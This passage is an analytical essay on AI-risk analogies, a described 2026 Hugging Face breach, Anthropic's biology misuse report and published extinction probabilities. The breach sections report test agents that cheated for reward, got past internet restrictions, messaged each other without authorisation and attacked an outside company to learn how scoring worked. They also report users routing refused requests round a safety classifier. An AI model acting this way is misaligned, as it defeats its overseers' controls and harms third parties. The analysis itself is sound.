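| Developers make hazards in order to study them | A danger that someone created for the sake of knowledge | Companies build models mainly to use or sell them | Crash-testing a car |
| AI can escape from a laboratory | A hazard that goes on doing harm outside | An operator can switch off a model running on its own computers | A genie that grants wishes too literally |
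| Developers should not regulate themselves | People who profit from their own safety decisions | One field may already have strong outside checks | Banks or airlines |

The pauses in virology are a limited precedent for a pause in AI development. Virologists stopped their ferret experiments in 2012, which shows that scientists can stop, but the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted a pause that was public, verifiable and binding on every important developer. The virologists' moratorium was voluntary, and the 2014 pause covered only federal funding. To stop a private company, a government has to pass a law or use some other power, and it still has no authority over companies abroad.

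The early history of nuclear weapons is less encouraging. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, by one account because the plan looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance (Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). Anyone who cites the virologists' moratorium as a precedent for pausing AI should explain why an attempt to pause AI would turn out more like the pause on the ferret experiments than like the Baruch Plan.

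The claim about making hazards has a different weakness. The two fields build things for different purposes. Ron Fouchier's team made a contagious bird flu virus to learn something, so if the knowledge was worthless, there was no reason to have the virus. If a dangerous test of an AI model teaches nobody anything, the company has a reason to drop the test but will still want the model. The comparison fits much better when a company switches off a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

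Defenders of virus enhancement argued that a pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. AI companies make a similar argument about their rivals. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as the models in the breach. That is probably right, but rivals differ from natural sources of a pandemic because governments can regulate companies and bargain with other governments.

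The comparison with pathogen research adds least to the objection to self-regulation. AI companies judge the safety of their own models, much as NIH decided whether work it was funding needed review. But people object to banks and airlines inspecting themselves for the same reason, so a speaker can make the point without mentioning viruses and avoid an argument about Covid.

### Whether to make the comparison at all

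David Manheim, who has written about both AI and biological risks, thinks people should mostly stop comparing them. Transformer quotes Manheim's remark that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing". Manheim points to three differences. Pathogens attack bodies, which have evolved defences and which doctors understand increasingly well, whereas AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure, markets or politics. Governments have long experience of fighting epidemics and a treaty against biological weapons, but very little comparable experience or international law for AI. Biologists also work to established safety standards and have known bodies to report to, which AI developers lacked when Manheim was writing.

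The difference in reporting has since narrowed slightly. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to disclose critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI told Booth that, with a threshold this high, companies would report only the worst incidents.

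All three differences suggest that the world is less prepared for AI than for pathogens. This seriously weakens the claim that copying the rules of a virology laboratory would be enough for AI developers, but it doesn't weaken the more modest claim that AI needs more oversight than it has.

Readers who replied to Manheim mostly objected to doing without analogies. One argued that nobody can explain anything without them, since even calling AI a "system" brings in whatever the listener knows about other systems. As an example of an analogy worth defending, this reader said that society is glad to have millions of hobbyists inventing programming languages but does not want them inventing viruses or ways to enrich uranium. A speaker can start with that contrast, the reader said, and then explain why AI belongs with the viruses and the uranium. Another reader said that a comparison is the fastest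 way to convey the problem to a complete beginner.

Manheim accepted comparisons that state what the two things have in common, for example that AI is like biological weapons in that countries may pursue it for power without appreciating the danger if it gets out of control. Manheim objected to saying only that AI is uncontrollable in the way pathogens are, or that governments should regulate it in the same way. By that point the two sides were close to agreeing. The hobbyist example is good because it identifies a specific feature, whether a careless amateur could hurt a great many people, and the speaker still has to show that AI has it. The argument from speed is worse. A few words about viruses may quickly give a beginner the idea of danger, but they also bring to mind contagion, Wuhan and Anthony Fauci, and a beginner can't tell which of these to ignore.

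Hatz takes a more favourable view of comparisons after reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. The fields differ greatly. Software is much harder to monitor than uranium, for instance, and private companies dominate AI, while states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Hatz still found the comparison useful, for reasons that don't require the fields to be closely alike. Writers could borrow concepts, as some did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into a theory of how rival states might deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI. They could also see what had failed before. Ambitious proposals became easier to discuss because serious people had once made similar ones about the bomb. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

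This review can establish only a limited amount because Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. A scholar who tried the comparison, found it useless and dropped it would not appear. The people who wrote these works had also studied the history, unlike most people who use such comparisons in a speech or a headline.

Virus research also offers a lesson about what failed before, which would be useful even if AI models were nothing like viruses. Under the 2017 rules, US reviewers examined only four projects in seven years, although far more biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might qualify. A law that covers only AI incidents with dozens of potential victims could similarly miss most of what matters.

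Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of how such metaphors affect policy. They include organisms, toxins and weapons of mass destruction, but virus research is not among the headings. Maas describes "battles of analogies" in the courts, where each side picks the comparison that suits it. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the software a sophisticated collage tool, which suggests copying. Others compared it to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which suggests no copying. Choosing the better comparison requires knowing how the software works, which neither comparison can establish.

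Even if an analogy is neither true nor false, the conclusion somebody draws from it can be false, and the conclusion is what ends up in a law. Maas is therefore too generous in arguing that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. In Maas's example, legislators who think of AI as a product will use product-safety law, which does nothing about risks that arise while a company is still developing the product. The Hugging Face breach is an example of such a risk, since OpenAI never intended to release the model most responsible for it.

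### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, so it had left off safeguards that it uses in its public products. It had intended them to have no direct internet access, but they got online anyway and then entered Hugging Face's systems to find material that would help them cheat on the test.

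In a fuller account published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the models' behaviour to cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the models discussed. An OpenAI team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know the extent of this activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems when OpenAI got in touch.

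An outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. They examined the behaviour of the agents, which are separate runs of a model that each work on a task. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

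The investigators also corrected OpenAI's initial account of the motive, which was that the models were after the answers to the test. The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours, but their written reasoning shows concern that the scoring system would reject an answer obtained by cheating. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined despite noting that the attack was outside their task. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

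These findings have limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and had the right to remove non-public information, although the investigators reported no important removals beyond those they marked. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they described as often unreliable. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists questions outside the investigators' remit, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the intrusion went. The public depends mainly on the companies involved for answers to both of these questions.

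### "Escape", "lab leak" and "warning shot"

Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, that the models had "escaped a controlled testing environment", and Booth wrote that they "broke containment". These words are accurate in that the models got past limits OpenAI had set, but they mislead anyone who takes them to mean that the models wanted to be free, because the agents were trying to pass a test.

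The model also did not get out the way a virus does. OpenAI describes agents running commands on other companies' machines, which is different from a model copying itself there and carrying on alone. OpenAI was able to stop the test runs and lock away the model that had done most of the damage, whereas a laboratory cannot recall a virus that has already infected someone outside.

"Lab leak" is a more loaded phrase. Most people know it from the argument over Covid, so it suggests millions of deaths, a disputed cause and a cover-up. The public learned the cause of the Hugging Face breach within days of hearing about it. Booth judged the immediate consequences limited, although the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more harm.

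In another way, the phrase is too mild. A virus escapes when a filter fails or a worker becomes infected; it does not search for weak points. OpenAI tightened its controls in early July, and within days the agents had found another way onto the internet. Barriers that would contain a virus may not contain a system that looks for gaps in them. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on biosafety levels, which were not designed for that type of hazard.

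OpenAI itself adopted the phrase "warning shot" in its August account. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the breach a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get. People who use the phrase claim that the incident revealed a danger and that something worse will follow unless somebody acts. The published reports support the first claim well. Capable agents got round technical controls, coordinated through unapproved channels, and attacked a company that had nothing to do with their test. The second claim is a forecast, and supporting it would require evidence about how much harder it is to cause a disaster than a data breach, and how quickly developers are improving their defences.

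The breach also surprised insiders less than it surprised the public. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that an Anthropic model called Mythos Preview had escaped its test environment and reached the internet by April, with little reaction from the press or politicians. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. So the breach was probably one of a series, which makes the forecast of further trouble more believable.

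### Objections from Klonick and Higgins

The legal scholar Kate Klonick thinks most of this language helps OpenAI. Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) sorts the early reactions into three explanations of the breach. Enthusiasts attributed it to the models' ability. People worried about extinction agreed, and saw that ability as the problem. Many security specialists blamed OpenAI's poor containment. Klonick sides largely with the specialists, and accuses the company of "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that is based on an industry's grandest claims about itself and so also serves as advertising. Klonick thinks OpenAI described its own failure in a tone of awe, but did not orchestrate the breach for publicity.

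Klonick thinks this matters because the story people believe determines the remedy they choose. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed a law requiring large AI companies to report incidents and be able to shut down their systems. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI compared frontier models to biological weapons and renewed a call for an international ban on superintelligent AI. Klonick argues that a kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, whereas these models got out "because someone left the door open". In Klonick's view, the breach called for duller measures against a careless company, such as mandatory reporting, independent audits, liability for harm to others and security standards for internal tests.

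Klonick wrote four weeks before the August reports, which bear out much of the case against OpenAI. The company admitted to reduced safeguards and missed signs. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has audited systems used in nuclear plants, also told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed off. But the open-door comparison needs the same scrutiny as the others. Anyone can walk through an open door, whereas these agents worked at the problem for days and regained access after OpenAI had tightened its controls. The breach required both a careless company and a very capable model. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* was right to complain that few people seemed ready to face the breach's implications, since this was the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system planning and carrying out such an attack.

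Miotti's comparison with weapons has a weakness that Klonick doesn't mention. Countries could agree to ban biological weapons partly because they lost little by giving them up, but the companies and governments that want more powerful AI expect great benefits from it. Miotti would need to show that developers could not make superintelligent AI safe enough to be worth having, and a breach by today's models is only indirect evidence for that.

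In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) is more dismissive. Higgins criticises commentators who wrote of "rogue" agents and AI "civilizations", and argues that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict the agents. The criticism of "civilization" is fair, because the word adds no information beyond the count of agents and messages and suggests a society with purposes of its own. Higgins is also right that METR's narrow remit is a reason for caution, because so much depends on how good the safeguards were. But Higgins also says the agents were coordinating as instructed, which both August reports contradict. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone, though it does train some models to work in teams and believes the habit spread from that training.

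*The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, instead likens the models to a genie that does what it is asked in ways nobody wanted, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. This comparison fits the evidence about motive better than "escape" does, but it directs attention to how developers train and instruct their models and away from how they contain them. Khlaaf's comparison with nuclear plants emphasizes containment, because operators there often keep important systems physically disconnected from the internet.

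Each comparison therefore leads to its own remedy, but the remedies overlap. Borelli compares the breach to a lab leak and Klonick compares it to a door left open, yet both want the law to require companies to report such incidents. A proposal that holds up under different comparisons is more likely to be sound than one that depends on a single comparison.

### Turning the comparison against AI companies

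In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (October 2026), the virologist Angela Rasmussen retells the year's AI incidents as if they had happened in virology. In her version, viruses keep leaking from rival laboratories whose owners boast about how dangerous the viruses are. An imagined member of the public comments on each new leak, at first suggesting an investigation. Later, with leaks on several continents and the laboratories still in charge of their own safety, this person wonders whether Congress is paying attention.

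The satire depends on Rasmussen's opening claim that no real laboratory could behave like this, because institutions, local and national governments and sometimes international bodies regulate virology. Borelli had used the same comparison two months earlier, but presented virology as the field that escaped proper oversight, whereas Rasmussen presents it as having the oversight that AI companies lack. Both are partly right. Virologists work under many more safety rules than AI developers do, but those rules have had large gaps, notably for privately funded work. Rasmussen goes too far in writing that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks", since Marc Lipsitch and Fouchier spent years arguing about whether some virologists were taking such risks.

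The satire is an argument that anyone who would demand outside oversight of a leaking virus laboratory should, for consistency, demand it of a leaking AI company. The parallel is imperfect, because a leaked virus can spread without further help from the laboratory, while OpenAI could shut down the runs behind the breach. Rasmussen's imaginary public therefore has more reason to panic than the real one. This difference matters much more to the case for closing AI companies than to the case for outside inspectors. The case for inspectors requires only that a company can harm people who never agreed to the risk, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's test.

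Rasmussen dismisses the literal claim that AI makes biological weapons more likely. In a September post quoted by Honigsbaum, Rasmussen accused people in AI of raising "imaginary bioweapons" to keep others from examining the safety of their own products, and called this an attempt to evade regulation. Companies can be careless with their models and also exaggerate what those models can do in biology. The accusation of evading regulation is harder to support, because in the letter that prompted the argument, Amodei asked the government to regulate the industry.

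## Checking the evidence behind a warning

Angela Rasmussen's phrase "imaginary bioweapons" is a claim that people can check. Much of the disputed evidence came from a report that Anthropic published on 10 September 2026, which described five cases where scientists' use of its Claude models for biology worried the company. Within days, writers had described the same five cases as possible weapons research, actual weapons research, a foreign plot and ordinary science. Checking each part of the warning separately helps show who was right.

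### Four parts of a warning

Most warnings combine four kinds of statement. An observation reports what somebody saw, counted or measured. An inference is a conclusion, based on observations, about something nobody saw, such as a user's purpose. A forecast describes what will happen, and a recommendation proposes what to do about it. Speakers often don't separate the four. For example, "Scientists are using chatbots to build bioweapons, so we must stop them before there is an attack" contains all of them, but only the scientists' use of chatbots has been observed.

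Each part of a warning needs its own support. An observation needs a known source and a record that others can inspect. An inference is harder to check, because it depends on whether the evidence would have looked different if the conclusion were false. A forecast needs a list of what still has to happen before anyone is hurt. A recommendation needs reasons to think it would work and an account of what would be lost if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

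Uncertainty grows along the chain because each step depends on the one before it. Suppose a listener is 90 percent sure of an observation, thinks the inference 50 percent likely if the observation is right, and thinks the forecast 20 percent likely if the inference is right. The listener should give all three being right a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9 percent. The recommendation may still be a good one, because people sensibly buy smoke alarms against much smaller risks. The forecast could also come true by another route, so refuting the inference doesn't by itself refute the forecast or the recommendation.

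### What Anthropic saw

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is mostly about hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons. Its biology section rests on direct evidence: the messages people sent to Claude, the accounts they used and the routes their traffic took. Anthropic also runs a classifier, software that screens requests for dangerous biology. The five cases had quite different outcomes.

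| Subject | What the user wanted from Claude | What the safeguards did | Evidence about purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Help with a grant application for gain-of-function research | The classifier blocked the application, but Claude later helped edit research papers | The work was to take place at a military research institute; it could also help vaccine development |
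| Bird flu | Weeks of help with study design, data analysis and writing | The classifier confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | A credible institution; the work could also help detect a natural pandemic strain early |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour | The classifier let the work through | A state-associated laboratory; the application focused on weakening a virus |
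| Venoms | A catalogue of toxins and software for designing new ones | The classifier let most of the work through | An explicit aim of finding painkillers and other drugs; state support |
| Toxins | Computer redesign of toxins, and progress reports | The classifier let most of the work through | Mostly medical aims; the user told Claude to keep descriptions vague |

None of the five cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. All five users reached Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and the company banned the accounts it found.

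Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, along with details of the organisms and methods. It explained that the people involved were working scientists, that it was not claiming they had intended harm, and that identifying them could endanger them. Those are decent reasons, but without the withheld information outsiders cannot check the military connection, which was much of what made the chikungunya case look suspicious. Volz reported in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that two former US officials had reviewed the report before its release, but this is a weaker check than examining the conversations behind it.

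The cases in Anthropic's report were also selected. The company describes them as its most notable and novel examples, and says they aren't typical misuse. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic report* that the company did not say how many of the 35 had notable potential for harm. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the problem is rare (two of the 35, say) or common (fifteen).

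### What Anthropic inferred

The report's main conclusion is narrower than much of the argument about it. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" routinely get round its controls and use Claude for research that could do good or harm, often knowing that it could do either. It wrote that the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats made worse by Claude. The company's records support most of its conclusion well. In the chikungunya case, the operator of a platform serving dozens of life scientists built a feature to send requests that Claude would refuse to a more permissive model. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator was back within days.

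Some claims in the report go beyond its evidence. Anthropic describes the bird flu project as a research plan "in its very early phases", and file labels suggested that the group probably had physical samples of the virus. A few paragraphs later, the report cites the same case as evidence of "active wet-lab research programs" that develop both the knowledge and the materials for dangerous pathogens. That may be true, but someone who reads only the later sentence will think Anthropic saw a laboratory at work, when it saw a plan and some data files.

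The users' purpose is the hardest thing to infer, and Anthropic declined to infer it. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from these cases whether the research was related to a weapons programme. All the pathogens were current public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. Military involvement was not conclusive either, since the US military also pays for research on diseases that might infect its troops. Koblentz would want to see the scientists' publications, the institution's connections and funding, and other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme.

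Koblentz thought that evading Anthropic's controls could point to a secret programme, or just to scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 biologists use Claude from blocked countries and ten of them work on weapons. All 1,000 have to hide where they are, so learning that a user did so leaves the chance of a weapons link at 1 percent. Asking for vague descriptions in a progress report is more informative. If five of the ten weapons scientists do that, and so do 50 of the other 990, then five of the 55 users who ask are working on weapons, or about 9 percent. That is reason enough to investigate, though such a user is still ten times as likely to be innocent as to be working on weapons.

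Anthropic argued that skilled wrongdoers hide their intentions behind plausible science. Its example was Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. The example shows that innocent-looking research can serve a weapons programme, even without the researchers' knowledge, but it doesn't show how often this happens. If users who look harmless are as suspect as those who look malicious, nothing a scientist does could lower the suspicion.

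The two reviewers were much more certain than Anthropic about the purpose of the research. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, told Volz that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the CDC, said they supported concerns about "bad actors" trying to improve their chances of building pathogens. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in the same article, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." The five cases do not justify the reviewers' confidence, though Weber and Monarez may have had other reasons for it.

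The critics went too far in the other direction. The Scripps virologist in Honigsbaum's article saw "basic research with scary names", which fairly describes the orthopoxvirus and venom cases. It is a poor answer to the bird flu case, because the disputed ferret experiments were also basic research, and nobody accused the scientists of building weapons. An accident with an enhanced virus would be just as deadly even if the researcher had meant well. Anthropic mentions accidents only briefly and should have said more about them, because that part of its warning doesn't depend on guessing anyone's intentions.

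### How the claim changed in the press

Anthropic said that people had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Some outlets kept this caution by including the word "possible" in their headlines, as in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* and FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

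Other articles changed "could support" to "to develop". Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* began by saying that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", and Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* also described models "being used to develop biological weapons". This wording presents an inference that Anthropic had refused to make as an observation.

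The Fox News headline *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors plotting virus* (2026) added certainty in two places. "Exposed" suggests that the threat is an established fact, and "plotting" implies that the scientists had a hostile purpose. The article says early on that Anthropic was not claiming the researchers intended to make weapons, but people who saw only the headline were told the opposite.

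Careful reporters added certainty as well. In the New York Times, Volz opened with "several potential plots", a description that the rest of the article largely undercuts. "Potential" does little to soften this, because a plot requires someone who intends harm. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported*, Ortutay (2026) attributed the cyberattacks, the surveillance and the biology all to "bad actors". Anthropic had invited this by including scientists whose intentions it did not know in a report about thieves, spies and propagandists.

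Some of the largest changes came from people with medical or scientific training. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, introduced the five cases with the statement that some people "are already trying to use AI to do harm". It described the venom researcher as building a system to make toxins more harmful, although Anthropic had reported that the explicit aim was to develop medicines. Gounder wrote that the orthopoxvirus researcher wanted to make viruses better at evading immune defences, but the application was about understanding that ability and removing it to weaken a virus. Gounder also quoted Koblentz's doubts at length, so this was probably a mistake by someone trying to be fair. It is still a reason to check the original document, even when an expert wrote the summary.

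A less noticed exaggeration made the safeguards look more effective than they were. Many of the headlines said that Anthropic had "blocked" or "disrupted" the research, and Gounder's subtitle referred to five chats that it had blocked. The classifier did stop the chikungunya grant application, but the bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and the orthopoxvirus application was finished in an hour. The two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered until Anthropic banned the accounts, after Claude had already helped. A reader who believed the headlines would have been too sure both that the scientists were dangerous and that the safeguards had stopped them.

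### How much AI helps

Even a real weapons scientist might get nothing useful from a chatbot, so a warning about AI also needs evidence of uplift. The five cases provide very little. Anthropic judged that Claude's help in the bird flu case was "primarily clerical" and that a stronger model would have given substantially more help. The Stanford synthetic biologist similarly thought the effect on biosecurity had been modest so far. Claude seems to have helped more in the orthopoxvirus case, where it drafted everything from the central hypothesis to the statistical plans, but nobody knows how long the scientist would have taken alone or whether the application was any good. Measuring uplift requires a comparison with similar people who don't have the AI.

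Test scores, the most common evidence, don't provide that comparison. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, from the Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions matched to their expertise. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored about 44 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts.

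High scores on biological risk tests are strong evidence that models know things that used to take years to learn, but weaker evidence about what a person could do with the answers. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Epoch AI examined the tests of eight AI companies. It concluded that models quickly reach the top of the published tests, and that high scores are not strong evidence that an amateur could build a weapon. Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer show that a model is safe, and passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Epoch AI still thought the companies' precautions were largely justified.

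Trials with people provide more direct evidence. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

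AI companies have run similar trials on planning. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes controlled trials in which some participants had help from its models and others had only the internet. In the trial Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts scored them. The plans averaged 25 percent without AI and 63 percent with Opus 4. The groups were small, and a high score doesn't mean the writer could carry out the plan.

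Only a laboratory trial can test that last step. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled the stages of working with a virus. Half could use AI models as well as the internet. Four of the participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of those without it (6.6 percent).

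Anyone going by test scores alone would have expected a much bigger difference. But AI may still have had an effect. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been a slight hindrance or a large benefit. So few participants finished the whole sequence that the study could have detected only a very large effect on finishing it.

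These studies suggest that AI in 2025 greatly improved what novices could work out on a computer but helped them much less at the laboratory bench. Neither finding transfers easily to Anthropic's five cases, because the users were working scientists. They had less to learn than novices, and they already had bench skills and, in some cases, high-containment facilities, so the obstacle that held back the novices would not have stopped them.

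Anthropic has published less about trained users than its argument needs. Its September report states that tests clearly showed that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were "well below" the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity policy specialist interviewed by 80,000 Hours, described the company's trials with PhD-level participants differently. By his account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little uplift, Opus 4 gave them a meaningful amount, and Opus 4.5 came close to a critical threshold that Anthropic had set in advance. Both accounts could be correct if "meaningful" refers to different tasks or levels of skill. To judge a warning that uses the word, a reader needs to know who received the help, what they were trying to do, and what the comparison group had.

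### What the models may do next

Anthropic forecasts that its models' effect on biology, good and bad, will only increase as they approach or exceed expert performance. Recent history supports this forecast. *How to solve AI biosecurity* cites a December 2024 review by researchers from several universities and companies, which concluded that the models of the time "do not pose an immediate risk". By April 2025 OpenAI was warning that its models were approaching its "high risk" level. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026, so its weak result is a poor guide to what a novice could do now. Somebody should run a new trial, since we can't assume that it would show a large effect either.

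More general predictions of AI-made plagues depend on steps that no chatbot trial covers. In August 2026, The New York Times (2026) reported that scientists at the Arc Institute in California had used AI to create new kinds of viruses for the first time. They used a model trained on patterns in natural DNA rather than a general chatbot, and they had the facilities of a research institute. The result makes it harder to argue that AI can only repeat what is already in textbooks, but it doesn't show much about how soon anyone could design a virus that spreads among people and kills them.

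Jetelina, in the article on Portside, gives two reasons to doubt that this will be easy. Somebody still has to grow, modify and handle the organism, and viruses tend to be either very lethal or very contagious, seldom both. The laboratory work is a serious obstacle for amateurs but a much smaller one for a state laboratory. Smallpox is an exception to the second point, since it spread widely and killed about three in ten people it infected. Moulange rejects the saying that nature is the world's worst bioterrorist because engineers have improved on nature in many other fields, such as making stronger materials. That is a reason to think a worse virus is possible, but the comparison is limited because a virus, unlike a material, has to survive its host's immune defences.

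### Which remedies the cases support

Anthropic recommends that companies offer their most powerful biology capabilities only to vetted users, and that they keep enough data to notice misuse. The orthopoxvirus and toxin cases support vetting well. The classifier could not distinguish a medical project from a harmful one because the requests would have looked the same, so the remaining option is to check who is asking. This reasoning holds even if all five users were honest. Vetting would also burden honest scientists, especially those in countries that draw suspicion or without a well-known employer.

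The chikungunya case shows the limits of one company's vetting. A banned operator returned under new identities, and requests that Claude refused could go to another company's model. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a pseudonymous essay from June 2026, had already argued that Chinese models would make restrictions on American ones pointless within a year. "Pointless" is too strong, because a delay gives defenders time to prepare. But anyone who recommends vetting has to explain what happens when another model does not require it.

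Others drew larger conclusions from the same report. Weber wanted to deny these models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea, arguing that those countries "continue to develop prohibited biological weapons". The report can't support that claim, because its biology section names no countries. Thomas Inglesby, one of the leading critics of the ferret experiments, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases, but warned that no US policy requires companies to test their models for such risks. Gounder likewise pointed out that Anthropic could have chosen not to produce the classifier or the report. This argument relies least on the five cases, since it depends on what the law requires rather than on what a chikungunya researcher was planning.

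Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarised a RAND study, published in August, that called AI-enabled bioweapons a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk and proposed nine ways to reduce it. Anthropic's evidence fits that description better than it fits "weapons developers" or "imaginary". The company showed that state-linked scientists were using its models, against its rules, for research that could be dangerous, and that its filters let much of this research through. It did not show that any of the scientists was making a weapon, or that Claude had helped anyone get closer to making one.

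## Checking a stated probability of catastrophe

Anthropic's report on the five biology cases gave no probability that anyone would be harmed. In the same week, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but was worried about future models that could improve themselves.

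It is easier to hold someone to a number than to a phrase. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI. One listener may take "meaningful" to mean 2 percent and another 40 percent. But a number helps only if listeners know which event it refers to and the date by which that event would occur.

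### The figures in public use

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, gave the best-known figure. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction within three decades, according to NDTV's *Geoffrey Hinton, godfather of AI, warns technology could wipe out humanity*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists this alongside Elon Musk's figure of up to 20 percent and Dario Amodei's 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes where nearly everyone survives.

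Groups have given estimates too. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 people before a February 2026 summit on existential risk, and their estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Readers of the survey pointed out that people who think the risk is small seldom become AI safety leaders. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk.

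Two more sets of figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the latest estimates of catastrophe from a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting contests). The other set is from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute revisited in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

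| Who and when | Event | Deadline | Probability | Source |
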